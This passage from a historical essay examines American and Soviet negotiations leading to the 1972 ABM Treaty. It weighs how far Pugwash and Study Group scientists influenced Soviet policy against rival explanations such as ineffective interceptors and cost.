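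The choice of sites was also hard to reconcile with the system's official purpose. A thin defense against China could rely on the long-range Spartan missile, which did not need a suburban base, but the short-range Sprint missile had to stand close to whatever it protected. A suburban site therefore looked like the start of the thick city defense that McNamara had rejected.

In the spring of 1969 Bethe, York, Kistiakowsky and Rathjens testified against the system before Senate committees, and Wiesner helped edit a book of essays criticizing it. Rathjens and Wiesner had argued with Shchukin in Moscow fifteen months earlier, and they were now making a similar case to their own legislators, who could refuse to fund the system.

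Nixon replaced Sentinel with a plan he called Safeguard. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001), a collection of declassified records, describes twelve planned sites to defend against an accidental Soviet launch or a small Chinese force. The first two, near Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana, would protect Minuteman silos. This addressed the suburban complaint and part of the scientists' case. But other sites were eventually to defend cities and industry, so Soviet planners still had reason to see Safeguard as the start of a national defense.

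In August 1969 the Senate split evenly over funding, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in the administration's favor. Burr attributes the weak support in Congress to hostility to the military-industrial complex, worries about the arms race and doubts about whether the equipment would work. The scientists had been supplying arguments on the last two for years. Their influence is easier to trace in Congress than anywhere in the Soviet record, though fewer senators might have listened without the suburban protests.

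### What Nixon and Kissinger wanted

Kissinger, who had attended the three days of talks in Moscow in 1967, was now Nixon's national security adviser. On May 23, 1969, he sent the president an assessment of possible agreements. He wrote that a ban on missile defense was "probably not in our interest" because it would leave the Soviet Union better able to retaliate after an American first strike.

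Doty had told the Moscow meeting that both sides needed a secure second strike. Kissinger understood this, but he doubted that an American president facing heavier Soviet retaliation would be as resolute in a crisis, so he considered anything that made that retaliation more certain a political disadvantage. Soviet planners who suspected that an American defense would serve American offense were, in this instance, largely right about White House thinking. Kissinger reasoned much as Doty did about the American force, and objected to a ban on MIRV because it might leave the United States with too few warheads to answer a Soviet first strike.

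Nixon and Kissinger wanted a limited missile defense, and they wanted to use it as a bargaining chip for limits on Soviet offensive missiles. In 1969 they had no plan for a treaty that would restrict each country to two sites. Nixon appointed to the negotiating delegation Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who had campaigned for Safeguard in Congress.

### What the Soviet delegates said at Helsinki

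SALT opened in Helsinki on November 17, 1969, with Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, facing Vladimir Semenov, a career diplomat. The Americans arrived expecting to have to explain why defenses were dangerous. Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* reported that the interceptors around Moscow alarmed them because they thought placing interceptors near a city showed that the Soviet Union wanted a first-strike capability. The article said they were trying to explain this to the Russians.

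Semenov seems to have needed little explanation of why missile defense could be destabilizing. The earliest report of a Soviet negotiator calling it that comes from this opening round, in a memorandum that Kissinger sent Nixon on January 22, 1970. Burr paraphrases Semenov rather than quoting him, so Semenov's exact words are uncertain, as is whether he meant all defenses or only American ones. Kissinger missed the significance and told Nixon that Moscow most likely wanted a limited system against third countries. Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on."

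Other Soviet diplomats were saying similar things that winter. In early February 1970 Smith had lunch at the Soviet embassy with Dobrynin and his colleague Yuly Vorontsov. According to the State Department record, both men repeatedly returned to missile defense. They did not believe that Safeguard was aimed at China, and Dobrynin said that people elsewhere in the American government had told him otherwise. Vorontsov wondered aloud why his own government directed all its publicity against American missile defense and none against MIRV.

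Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat whom Nazarkin quotes, remembered the early talks differently. He recalled that the Americans mainly wanted to limit missile defense, while the Soviets, who were making progress on their own defenses, wanted to limit offensive weapons. His account fits 1967 well, but for early 1970 the embassy record is more reliable because Smith wrote it up within days.

Soviet defense plans were shrinking too, and von Hippel gives the final number of interceptors as 64. In August 1970 the CIA reported that the Soviet Union had significantly scaled back its missile defense, probably because it recognized that a determined attack could saturate or exhaust the system. The CIA inferred this motive from what the Soviet Union was building. If the inference was right, Soviet officials had accepted that defenses would not work, whether or not they accepted the rest of the American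 scientists' case.

### An offer Washington did not expect Moscow to accept

In April 1970 the Americans proposed that each country defend only its national capital. It is unclear how Nixon and Kissinger came to offer this. Burr thinks they may have expected the Soviets to refuse, which would have helped them ask Congress for more Safeguard sites. The Soviet delegation quickly showed interest. This alarmed Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, because senators would see even less reason to pay for Safeguard if they learned that Moscow would accept this limit.

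In August the Soviet side confirmed its choice. Washington then spent more than a year trying to back out of its own proposal, as the successive offers in Burr's records show.

| Date | American offer | Soviet response |
|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | One site each, around the capital | Interest, then firm acceptance in August |
| August 1970 | Capitals only, or no defenses at all | Stayed with capitals only |
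| March 1971 | Four American sites at missile fields, one Soviet site at Moscow | Rejected as absurd |
| July 1971 | Each side chooses its capital or three missile fields | No agreement |
| By September 1971 | Each side chooses its capital or two missile fields | Proposed one capital and one missile field each |
| April 1972 | Two sites each, at least one of them at a missile field | Agreed on one capital and one missile field each |

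The four-to-one offer came from Nixon's worry about Congress. He had asked it to pay for missile-field sites and could hardly let his negotiators give them up at the same time. In March 1971 he told Secretary of State William Rogers that he wanted the American position at SALT to match his budget requests. The delegation thought the offer hopeless, but Nixon believed it might help by making the Soviets fear that Safeguard would grow into a national defense.

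In January 1971 Wayne Smith and Helmut Sonnenfeldt, two of Kissinger's aides, reported that against the worst threat they expected in 1979, the four-site Safeguard system would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defense at all. They thought Congress highly unlikely to fund a wider defense and feared it might cancel Safeguard altogether, but they wanted to keep building it as a bargaining chip. In August Kissinger admitted to Harold Brown, a member of the delegation, that he had "no military rationale" for the missile-field sites. The critics who had testified in 1969 would have agreed with Kissinger and his aides about Safeguard's military value.

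Safeguard probably did help as a bargaining chip. In 1967 Kosygin had refused to discuss missile defenses separately from offensive weapons. By the winter of 1970–71, with the talks stuck over American aircraft based in Europe, his government was pressing to settle missile defense first. Kissinger, negotiating privately with Dobrynin, held out for a simultaneous freeze on offensive missiles and got it in the agreement that Nixon announced on May 20, 1971. The Soviet government would have had little reason to make that concession if it had not cared about Safeguard.

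The American ABM program could serve as a bargaining chip only if it survived in Congress, and the scientists had tried hard to end it. Had one more senator voted with them in August 1969, Moscow might have felt less need to sign an agreement. But Congress's reluctance also made tight limits easier for Nixon to accept, since he was giving up sites he was unlikely to get. Von Hippel says that Nixon "was forced to cash in" the American system. "Forced" fits the staff papers of 1971 better than Nixon's conduct that spring, when he was still asking Congress for a fourth site.

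### Shchukin across the table

At least one Soviet delegate to SALT had almost certainly argued with Doty's group. Smith's memorandum of the embassy lunch names Shchukin among the Soviet delegates who had made a good impression on him, and the American records of the talks list him as Aleksandr N. Shchukin. The National Security Archive gives the same name for the radio engineer and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission who was in Moscow in 1967. Colonel General Gryzlov, who was responsible for arms control at the General Staff and had watched from the back row in 1967, probably took part in SALT too. The State Department's *Index* to its SALT volume lists a "Gen. Gryzlov", without a first name, in a document from the Vienna round of 1970.

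In 1967 Shchukin had argued that missile defense was right and moral at every level of armaments and mocked a thin system as a cobweb. On November 30, 1971, in Vienna, he proposed that the treaty explicitly "exclude the possibility of the defense of the territory of the country". Each side would have one site around its capital and one at a missile field. His wording led to Article I of the treaty.

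Smith was pleased, and on December 8 he wrote to Kissinger that the proposal was "evidence" that Moscow accepted the theory of mutual deterrence. If so, the man who had told the Americans that defense was always moral had changed his mind and now proposed a ban on defending his own country.

The delegation's first reaction was cooler. It suspected that Shchukin had offered a broad principle to avoid the detailed limits that the Americans wanted on radars and on future technologies such as lasers. He was certainly resisting those limits. At the same meeting he objected that no serious treaty prohibited "something unknown". On December 10 he asked why new devices should be banned if they did the same job as existing ones more cheaply, but he added that the agreement would stop anyone from using them to defend a whole territory.

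Shchukin's statements are also weak evidence of what he personally thought. Soviet delegates spoke on instructions, and the armed forces and defense industries were strongly represented in the delegation. When two of its diplomats, Oleg Grinevsky and Nikolai Kishilov, met American counterparts in a small working group, they wore hidden recorders so that the military could check that they had given away no secrets. Shchukin, a deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, was therefore unlikely to be improvising.

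His presence at both Doty's meeting and SALT is still suggestive, because it means that someone who drafted the Soviet position on missile defense, or at least had to defend it, had heard the scientists' case at length and argued back. But he could have reached the same conclusion on his own, since he could see from his post how poorly the Moscow system would do against a serious attack. The Soviet government could also have sent him to both because he knew about radars.

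### The last bargaining

By early 1972 the Soviet side had accepted the American position on future systems, provided that it appeared in an agreed statement attached to the treaty. In April the two delegations flew to Lapland to ski. On the flight back to Helsinki, Raymond Garthoff, the executive secretary of the American delegation, discussed the remaining problems with Grinevsky and Kishilov. Garthoff had helped brief Doty's group before its trip in December 1967. He suggested, as his personal view, that each country might have one site at its capital and one at a missile field. On April 22 Brezhnev read this arrangement out to Kissinger, who was secretly in Moscow, and said it reflected an American proposal. Kissinger was irritated to learn that it had come from an adviser to his own delegation, but accepted it.

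After two years of American bargaining, the treaty allowed twice as many missile defense sites as Moscow had been willing to accept in August 1970, when it agreed to defend only its capital. Smith and Brown would have preferred no defenses at all, but Nixon later forbade the delegation to raise that option. From mid-1970, therefore, the White House was a bigger obstacle to strict limits on missile defense than the Kremlin.

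The limits on offensive weapons were much weaker. The Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union up to 1,607 ICBM silos and 740 launch tubes on submarines, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began*, but it left out bombers and did not cap warheads. Either country could put MIRVs on its missiles. Kosygin's 1967 objection, that countries which gave up defenses would spend more on offense, still applied. Smith had warned the Soviet delegation on May 9 that the United States might leave the ABM Treaty if the two countries did not reach a fuller agreement on offensive arms within five years.

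### Pugwash and the Study Group during SALT

The scientists kept meeting while the governments negotiated. In October 1969, a few weeks before the Helsinki talks began, the annual Pugwash conference met at Sochi. Its executive committee had settled the agenda in Moscow early that year, and on March 7 Bernard Feld, the physicist who had carried Doty's letter to Millionshchikov in 1967, sent it to his American colleagues. The archive folder *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR* includes items on pollution, the wasteful use of natural fuels, international cooperation on energy, and aid to poorer countries. Missile defense was one of many subjects to be discussed in five or six days.

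The Study Group was better placed to contribute because it was small and its members knew the negotiators. Garwin joined its trips to Moscow, and in Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race* (2025) he recalls that he used to talk with Kissinger in his office before leaving. Some of the sessions took place at the Soviet Academy's headquarters. Sometimes the Russians left the Americans to talk among themselves. The physicist Yevgeny Velikhov assured them that no word would be missed, which they took to mean that someone was recording them.

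Garwin was recalling events from about fifty years earlier, and he does not say what he told Kissinger or what information he brought back. The White House papers contain little evidence that the channel was providing useful information when it mattered. In January 1970 Kissinger, a former member of Doty's group, still thought that Moscow wanted a limited national system. Either the scientists had not noticed how far the Soviet position had moved, or they had told him and he had not believed them.

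The 42 documents that Burr selected follow the negotiation almost clause by clause. In his account, positions change because of Congress, the Pentagon, Kissinger's private talks with Dobrynin, and the working diplomats. He does not attribute any change on either side to Pugwash or the Study Group. When Semenov spoke to Smith about the Americans who had argued with his government over missile defense, he singled out McNamara. Semenov said that Soviet officials had scolded McNamara in their newspapers for years but had since come to regard him very highly.

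The documents are nearly all American, and they would probably contain some trace of the scientists' meetings if those meetings had shaped American positions between 1969 and 1972. The lack of any trace is good evidence that they did not, but poor evidence about the Soviet side. The important Soviet decision of these years was to settle for a defense of Moscow alone. Soviet officials must have prepared it before the Americans made their offer in April 1970, because they could not otherwise have responded so quickly. Any contribution from Millionshchikov or Artsimovich would have come in Moscow in 1968 or 1969, in memoranda or conversations to which the Americans had no access.

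Artsimovich died on March 1, 1973, and Millionshchikov on May 27, a year and a day after Nixon and Brezhnev signed the treaty, so neither could help historians afterward. The Study Group ended in 1975. In 1980 Doty helped found a successor at the National Academy of Sciences, the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC). It has the same initials as his old committee at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Garwin, who sat on the new committee, said he hoped the Soviet recordings of the earlier meetings still existed.

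## The case that scientists changed Soviet policy

Several writers think scientists changed Soviet policy on missile defense, though any such change would have happened inside Moscow, where Americans could not observe it. Kubbig makes the strongest claim, crediting Pugwash and Doty's group with helping to convert the Soviet Union to the American scientists' approach to arms control, and with "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position" on missile defense. In the subtitle of his longer German text, *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg* (1996), he calls the episode a political success story.

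Evangelista is more guarded in *Unarmed Forces*. He concludes that scientists and other private groups working across borders sometimes played a crucial role by bringing information and ideas into a closed society and encouraging moderate responses over hard-line ones. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista 2023) lists limits on missile defense among the movement's successes and partial successes.

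If scientists changed Soviet policy on the ABM Treaty, American scientists must have persuaded Soviet ones, the Soviet scientists must have had access to their leaders, they must have used it to argue for limits, and the leaders must have acted on what they heard. Even if each of these four steps had an 80 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the whole account would have only a 41 percent chance. There is a good deal of evidence about the Soviet scientists' access to their leaders but very little about what anyone told Brezhnev.

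### How the Soviet scientists came round

Evangelista's two American witnesses thought Millionshchikov had become sympathetic to their argument by late 1964. In interviews Spencer published in *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash), 1994*, Rotblat told a fuller and slightly different story. He remembered that at the conference in India, Millionshchikov listened to the American case and explained why his own view was right. When they met in Venice the following year, Millionshchikov still supported Soviet missile defenses but wanted details of how they would affect the arms race. Rotblat concluded that Millionshchikov had put the American case to officials and generals at home and that they had asked for more. "In Russia he took our position," Rotblat said. "In our meeting, he took their position!" A little later, by this account, Millionshchikov accepted the American view completely.

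Rotblat inferred what had happened in Moscow from the questions Millionshchikov asked in Venice, and he was speaking almost thirty years later. In the transcript he dates the Indian conference a year late and Millionshchikov's death nine years late. The American record of December 1967 supports part of the story, because Millionshchikov admitted there that he dreaded a Soviet leader's questions, as he might well have done if he had already faced them once. But nothing he said at that meeting amounts to full acceptance of the American view.

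In a 1983 letter to the Federation of American Scientists, a committee of scientists within the Soviet Academy also credited American physicists with doing much to persuade leading Soviet physicists in the late 1960s that missile defenses were futile and counterproductive. The committee wrote a few months after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, and asked whether its American colleagues had changed their minds. Von Hippel (2013), who received the letter as the Federation's chairman, summarizes it in *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers*.

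This account is better evidence than an American's memory of winning the argument, because it comes from the side that changed its view. The committee's chairman, Velikhov, headed the fusion program that Artsimovich had once led, so he could have heard it from people who were there. But the committee was looking for American allies against Reagan's program, which gave it a reason to credit American scientists generously.

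The accounts variously date the persuasion to 1964, to the year after the Indian conference or later, and to the late 1960s. Jeremy Stone, who wrote the Federation's reply, went to Moscow five times in the late 1960s to argue for a treaty. Soviet scientists may have changed their minds gradually over several years rather than at a single meeting. The dates may also differ only because people remember them poorly.

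Evangelista found that some Soviet scientists had reached the same view by reading, as the events of 1964 show. Rani, in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, gives two reasons why conversation was still more persuasive. American articles discussed missile defense in terms of American interests, while at a private meeting an American could explain why limits would benefit the Soviet Union. Soviet participants also knew the Americans personally and could judge whether they were sincere. Rani thinks the meetings probably changed views that would otherwise have stayed the same, but considers the evidence weak.

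The meetings could also have helped Soviet opponents of missile defense find one another, even if they changed no one's mind. Criticizing a weapons program was dangerous in the Soviet Union, so it was very useful to know which colleagues agreed with you. Spencer (2007), in *Pugwash and the Bomb*, points out that people who travel to a conference together see how their own colleagues argue with foreigners. Sakharov, who could not attend, seems never to have recognized Artsimovich as a possible ally against missile defense, although he had known him since about 1951 and Artsimovich had complimented him on his best-known political essay.

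### Who could reach the leadership

Evangelista argues that Soviet scientists had privileged access to the leadership because it respected them, whereas American scientists had to compete with many other groups for a hearing. Rotblat described the Academy of Sciences as very powerful and partly responsible for military work, since many scientists under it worked on weapons projects. The Soviet Pugwash participants he remembered included Vasily Emelyanov, who headed the atomic energy commission, and the aircraft designer Tupolev.

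Communist Party files cited in *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) show how a proposal could reach the Soviet leadership. In early 1960 the American, British and Soviet governments were negotiating a nuclear test ban in Geneva. On January 5 Rotblat, a British physicist with no official position, wrote to Topchiev proposing a Pugwash meeting there to help resolve the technical disagreements. On January 26 the president of the Academy and a colleague asked the Central Committee for permission to send a delegation. The Committee's Secretariat, one of the highest bodies in the country, took up the matter on February 23, seven weeks after Rotblat's letter.

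These archive documents were written at the time, so they are much stronger evidence than anyone's memories. They confirm what Szilard's 1958 proposal had already suggested, that the leadership paid attention to Pugwash. But in both cases the scientists wanted permission to hold a meeting, which was much easier to get from the leadership than limits on a weapons program that the armed forces wanted.

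Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy during the 1960s, could approach the leadership more easily than Millionshchikov, his deputy. Rani writes that some of the Pugwash scientists' superiors were close to the top leaders, who greatly respected them, and that the president of the Academy would have discussed arms control with the scientists who attended. Rani gives only one instance of a senior scientist making a case like the Americans' to people with power over Soviet strategy, when Keldysh argued for a policy based on deterrence at an important meeting. That meeting concerned offensive missiles, though, and Keldysh could have reached his view without Pugwash. Rani doubts that the scientists decisively influenced the wider Soviet shift toward deterrence, because much of the push for it came from the military.

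The scientists' arguments could also have reached policymakers through the Military-Industrial Commission. Its officials knew how the Moscow interceptors were performing and could take a technical argument straight to the people who paid for them. Two of its deputy chiefs attended the December 1967 meeting, and one of them, Shchukin, later joined the official negotiations. But Shchukin, who had the closest known connection to Soviet missile policy of anyone at the meeting, argued harder against the Americans than any other Soviet participant and was, at least in public, among the least persuaded.

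The government also kept watch on the scientists to control them, which gave it another way to learn what they thought. According to Rani's summary of *Unarmed Forces*, the dispute between a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military delegate at the 1967 Pugwash conference caught the attention of political leaders. Evangelista also argues that a KGB officer who attended Pugwash meetings could have reported on them directly to the top leadership. If so, Soviet leaders could have learned that a prominent scientist favored limits even if no scientist dared to lobby them.

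The table sets each person's access beside the evidence that he used it to argue for limits on missile defense.

| Person | Route to the leadership | Evidence that he used it to argue for limits |
|---|---|---|
| Millionshchikov | Vice president of the Academy and, by Rotblat's account, a leading figure in the Soviet parliament | Rotblat's inference from his questions in Venice |
| Keldysh | President of the Academy | None on missile defense; one speech for deterrence at a meeting on offensive forces |
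| Artsimovich | Head of the fusion program | Later accounts, which give no date or occasion |
| Shchukin | Deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission and SALT delegate | His 1971 proposal to ban territorial defense, almost certainly made on instructions |
| Gryzlov | Arms control officer at the General Staff | None |

Rotblat's comments on Artsimovich show how weak the evidence of influence can be. Spencer asked him whether he recalled that Artsimovich had been important in convincing the Soviet government to give up missile defense. Rotblat answered, "Very much so, yes," and praised Artsimovich for disagreeing openly with other Soviet delegates and ignoring the KGB men. He did not describe Artsimovich speaking to a Soviet leader. Artsimovich's outspokenness at Pugwash is good evidence that he thought independently, but it shows little about whether he influenced the Soviet government.

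A senior post did not guarantee freedom either. Rotblat remembered that in 1973 Emelyanov signed a statement by a Pugwash working group he had led, and that a KGB officer who arrived late more or less forced him to withdraw his name. Rotblat thought Soviet officials worried more about a signed document that openly contradicted their policy than about what delegates said in discussion.

Soviet scientists had better access than American scientists did, but they complained in 1967 that Soviet generals had better access still. The military also had the test results for its own interceptors and could refuse to share them. Millionshchikov could probably have gotten a hearing, but he would have had to argue with people who knew more than he did about the system he wanted to limit.

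### Why a closed state might listen

Evangelista argues that the Soviet Union's centralized system made private citizens who sought to influence defense policy either powerless or very effective. In the United States, a scientist can take an idea to Congress, the newspapers and several government agencies, but opponents can do the same, so persuading one official settles little. During the debate over Safeguard, scientists testified in public and helped split the Senate evenly, but construction still went ahead.

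Soviet scientists had few ways to reach anyone with power. But Spencer, in *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, records Evangelista's view that if they reached the top leaders and their ideas caught on, the state would carry them out. After about 1989 the Party lost its monopoly on power, and activists could speak and organize freely. Yet they had less effect, because the leader they had persuaded could no longer make the rest of the government follow him. This is the paradox in the title of the 1995 article.

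Evangelista developed the argument from two cases in the 1980s, nuclear testing and missile defense, and von Hippel's account of those years shows how scientists could influence policy. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, set up seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site to show that outsiders could detect explosions. Many members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling body, objected. When Mikhail Gorbachev wondered whether to let the project proceed, Velikhov, one of his advisers, told him that the Americans were already there, and the project went ahead.

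Velikhov's work on missile defense is even closer to the case of the 1960s. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) reports that he was a technical adviser to the Central Committee and took part in its review, around 1980, of a plan for orbiting interceptors. The reviewers rejected the plan as too costly and vulnerable. In 1983 he led a critical study of Soviet proposals for laser defenses. He and the physicist Roald Sagdeev had advised Gorbachev, who called missile defense "sheer fantasy" in a 1985 interview with *Time* and over the next two years ended most of the programs of this kind that he had inherited. The adviser, his access, his advice and the leader's decision are all on record in this case, but nobody has assembled comparable evidence for 1968 to 1970.

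The argument also fits Gorbachev better than Brezhnev. Gorbachev could overrule his colleagues, but in the late 1960s the Soviet leadership decided collectively, and Kosygin could not make commitments on his own at Glassboro. The Soviet Union accepted one defended site around each capital in 1970, more than three years after Johnson's letter of January 1967, and a state that acted decisively on new ideas would not have needed that long.

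Evangelista could reply that the scientists needed those years to win over the top leaders, after which the government moved fast. That may be right, but the same reply could explain a delay of any length, so testing it would require independent evidence of when the leaders changed their minds. The Party leadership received Sakharov's letter of July 1967 and did not act on it, so reaching the top was not enough. The idea still had to appeal to leaders who had other reasons for wanting or refusing an agreement.

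Comparing issues offers another check, and Evangelista built *Unarmed Forces* around such comparisons. He looked at issues where private groups were active and others where they were not, and at cases where Soviet policy became more moderate and others where it did not. Abrams (2001), in a review also titled *Unarmed Forces*, praised him for weighing the groups' role against other explanations throughout. Nuclear testing turned out differently from missile defense, although the same scientists had much the same access to the same leaders. Rotblat called testing one of Pugwash's great issues from the beginning, yet no complete test ban came in Brezhnev's time. He thought the American Senate would have refused a complete ban in any case, so the Soviet side may not be to blame. Even so, something besides the scientists' access must explain the difference.

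### From access to advice

Rani examined the evidence in *Unarmed Forces* step by step and found very limited evidence that scientists appealed directly to Soviet leaders. Rani does not count this heavily against the case, because little evidence survives of any advice Soviet leaders received on arms control. By March 1994 Evangelista had worked in the Soviet archives and told Spencer that they held less than one might hope. *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson 2019) lists the conferences' privacy and the organization's complex structure among the difficulties for historians of Pugwash.

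Soviet scientists also had good reasons to avoid writing things down. When Kapitsa wrote to Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, in 1980 to protect Sakharov, his assistant, Alexander Rubinin, typed the letter because Kapitsa did not trust the typist. Rubinin told Spencer that Kapitsa insisted on communicating with people in power one-on-one. Someone who approached Brezhnev this way about missile defense might have left no trace. But historians know about Kapitsa's letter to Andropov and Sakharov's letter to the Party leadership. If Millionshchikov had campaigned for limits over several years, he would probably have put something on paper too, so the lack of any such letter in the published accounts is modest evidence that he did not.

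The case that Soviet leaders acted on the scientists' advice is mostly inferred from timing. Rani accepts Evangelista's argument that the scientists were prestigious and well connected, that Pugwash was well known, and that Soviet leaders came to understand the strategic objection to missile defense while Soviet scientists were pressing it. The Soviet government also began to use the American argument in public and in private talks with the Americans, which Evangelista takes as a sign that someone had taught it to Soviet leaders.

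American officials were explaining the same argument to the same leaders in the same years, so the timing is equally consistent with their influence. Understanding the argument also did not mean accepting it, as Kosygin had shown in London in February 1967. The scientists may well have helped Soviet leaders understand it, but it is much less clear that they helped bring about agreement. Rani adds that Soviet leaders may have adopted the vocabulary simply to signal that they were ready to negotiate.

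Rani gives about equal odds to two possibilities, that the scientists' warnings about stability were crucial and that the leaders would have agreed to limits anyway because their technical advisers had lost faith in missile defense. The scientists therefore have at most an even chance of having made the difference, even if they did everything else the case requires. Rani nevertheless calls Pugwash a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy, and one reader objected that this is hard to reconcile with even odds. In reply to another reader, Rani made the narrower claim that the talks were probably necessary for Soviet negotiators to want and propose extensive limits on missile defense, though not strictly necessary for the treaty.

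### Millionshchikov's list of treaties

On September 24, 1972, nine days before the ABM Treaty came into force, Millionshchikov drafted a memorandum on the first fifteen years of Pugwash for the Presidium of the Soviet Academy, its governing board. He wrote that participants had examined many important proposals and that governments had later taken up several of them and used them in working out treaties. Evangelista, who found the draft among Millionshchikov's papers in Moscow, reports that he named six agreements:

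- the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963;
- the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons;
- the treaty banning nuclear weapons from the seabed;
- the Biological Weapons Convention;
- the ABM Treaty;
- the SALT agreement on offensive missiles.

Millionshchikov, a Soviet insider who had attended the meetings, wrote the memorandum privately for Soviet readers within months of the signing. Unlike Rotblat, he was not recalling events from thirty years earlier. But Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues (2019), in *Article Review Forum No. 852*, describe the memorandum as an attempt to justify continued government support for Pugwash. An official with that aim would list every success he could plausibly claim, so we would expect a list much like Millionshchikov's whether or not the meetings had influenced the treaties.

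The length of Millionshchikov's list also makes it less believable. He credited Pugwash with almost every major arms control agreement of the previous decade, including the limits on offensive missiles, where Rani thinks it had little influence if any. Spencer knows of no independent proof for most of the list. Millionshchikov's own colleague Vinogradov had been far less confident. In December 1967 he told the Moscow meeting, with Millionshchikov in the chair, that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal. The Limited Test Ban Treaty was four years old by then. Vinogradov was thinking of a complete test ban, but he evidently did not regard the partial one as a Pugwash achievement.

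In a more useful passage, Millionshchikov wrote that Pugwash mattered because people who knew the problems well could talk there and then "unofficially inform" the government bodies that handled them officially. The Academy's leaders would have known whether Soviet delegates reported to the government, so he could not easily have invented this. The passage is good evidence that information from the meetings regularly reached Soviet officials, as the reports from the 1950s also suggest. But telling officials what the Americans think is different from urging them to agree, and in the passages Evangelista quotes, Millionshchikov did not claim to have urged them.

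### If the participants are left out

Most of the people who credit the scientists were in the movement themselves, or close to it. Rotblat ran Pugwash for its first sixteen years, Stone lobbied for the treaty, and von Hippel chaired the Federation whose members had argued for it. People who devote years to a cause tend to remember it as a success, and few of them would have been told if it had failed. Rotblat at least acknowledged that participants often had to wait years to see any effect, and when he suggested that Pugwash had influenced Andropov, he admitted that he had no definite evidence.

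The books and articles also draw on only a few sources, so when they agree, they are often repeating the same witnesses. Evangelista interviewed Doty, Ruina, Rotblat and Stone, all of them Western advocates of limits. Spencer, a longtime member of the Canadian Pugwash Group who regards the evidence on the ABM Treaty as "abundant", interviewed Rotblat and cites Evangelista for Millionshchikov's list. Rani relies mainly on Evangelista. Von Hippel's 1989 article refers readers to Garthoff, an official negotiator with less reason to flatter the scientists, but only in one footnote.

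Documents from the time support part of the case independently of those memories. The Central Committee files prove that the Party leadership followed Pugwash. Cleveland's 1967 report to NATO shows that Soviet officials knew the argument against missile defense and associated it with the meetings. Intelligence from that November indicates that Soviet scientists favored talks when their government was not yet willing to set a date. The December record shows that a senior weapons official and a General Staff officer were present when Americans argued against missile defense, and the SALT papers show that the weapons official proposed a ban on territorial defense four years later.

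The documents do not show that the Americans had changed anyone's mind. Soviet scientists who wanted talks in 1967 could have been worried about cost, or could have seen for themselves that decoys would defeat the interceptors. The documents also do not show a Soviet Pugwash participant advising a leader to limit missile defense. The claim that one did depends on Rotblat's guess about what Millionshchikov had been doing in Moscow before he came to Venice.

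## Rival explanations of the Soviet change

Between early 1967 and August 1970, the Soviet government went from publicly defending missile interceptors to accepting a limit of one defended area for each country, around its capital. Scientists may have helped bring this about, but Soviet leaders had other reasons to change course. Their interceptors were weak and expensive, their offensive missile force was catching up with the American one, and the United States had begun to build a defense of its own.

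A good explanation has to account for the timing, since Moscow put off talks in 1967 and agreed to them in 1968. It also has to account for the subject, because leaders who only wanted an agreement could have pursued one about something else. Finally, it has to show why Soviet diplomats began calling missile defense destabilizing, since they could have accepted limits on it without saying so.

### Interceptors that did not work

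The simplest explanation is that the Soviet Union gave up something it had little use for. A serious American attack would have overwhelmed the system around Moscow. Rani Martin, who assessed Pugwash in a 2022 case study, thinks that by 1972 Soviet leaders were fairly pessimistic about missile defense in the near term, largely because existing projects had failed and internal assessments had found the technology unworkable. The treaty allowed 100 interceptors around Moscow, and the Soviet Union ended up with 64, so it gave up little by accepting the limit.

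The dates also fit this explanation. The CIA reported the Soviet cutback in August 1970, the same month that the Soviet delegation confirmed it would accept limiting missile defenses to the two capitals. Analysts could have noticed a cutback only some time after Moscow ordered it, so the decision may well have come before the American offer in April. In that case, the Soviet Union agreed to little more than it had already decided to do. It also gave up the right to defend the rest of the country, but this would have mattered only if the technology improved.

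Poor performance is a reason to stop building interceptors, though, and Moscow could have stopped without a treaty. It gained from signing because the treaty also bound the United States. The weakness of its interceptors therefore explains why Moscow gave up little by signing, but not why it wanted a treaty. Governments also keep weak weapons for other reasons. Kissinger's aides wanted to keep building Safeguard as a bargaining chip even after finding that it would protect very few missiles.

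It is also unclear whether Soviet leaders had lost faith in missile defense. Evangelista thinks much misguided optimism about it remained in Moscow, and Martin finds the evidence inconclusive. The question matters because, if every technical adviser was pessimistic, the leaders could have accepted limits without hearing about stability from anyone.

Half of what American scientists told their Soviet colleagues in 1964 was that interceptors would not work against a determined adversary. Soviet engineers who reached this conclusion agreed with the Americans, but they had their own test results and would have found the problem without American help.

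### Cost

As premier, Kosygin had to worry about the Soviet economy, and he had complained to the British about the cost of missile defenses. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Emanuel Adler (1992) lists the hope of moving money to the civilian sector among several Soviet motives for signing that had nothing to do with the stability argument.

Missile defense had been expensive for years before the Soviet position changed. Foster raised the expense with Dobrynin in January 1964, and Moscow kept building. Cost can explain the timing of the change only if Soviet estimates rose or the budget became tighter, and the main accounts of the treaty cite no Soviet budget papers showing either.

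Soviet spending after the treaty also counts against this explanation. Martin points out that the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly after 1972, while the American one grew and then declined slightly. If Soviet leaders hoped to spend less on nuclear weapons overall, they did not act on that hope.

Cost may have mattered more narrowly, as part of the Soviet reaction to the American program rather than as a separate cause. Once the Americans started building, Moscow faced the expense of matching their system and of adding missiles to get past it, and a mutual limit would avoid both expenses.

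### Recognition as an equal

In early 1967 the United States had a clear lead in ICBMs, and Gromyko had some reason to suspect that Washington talked of stability to preserve that lead. The Soviet Union then built ICBMs rapidly and had closed the gap by 1972.

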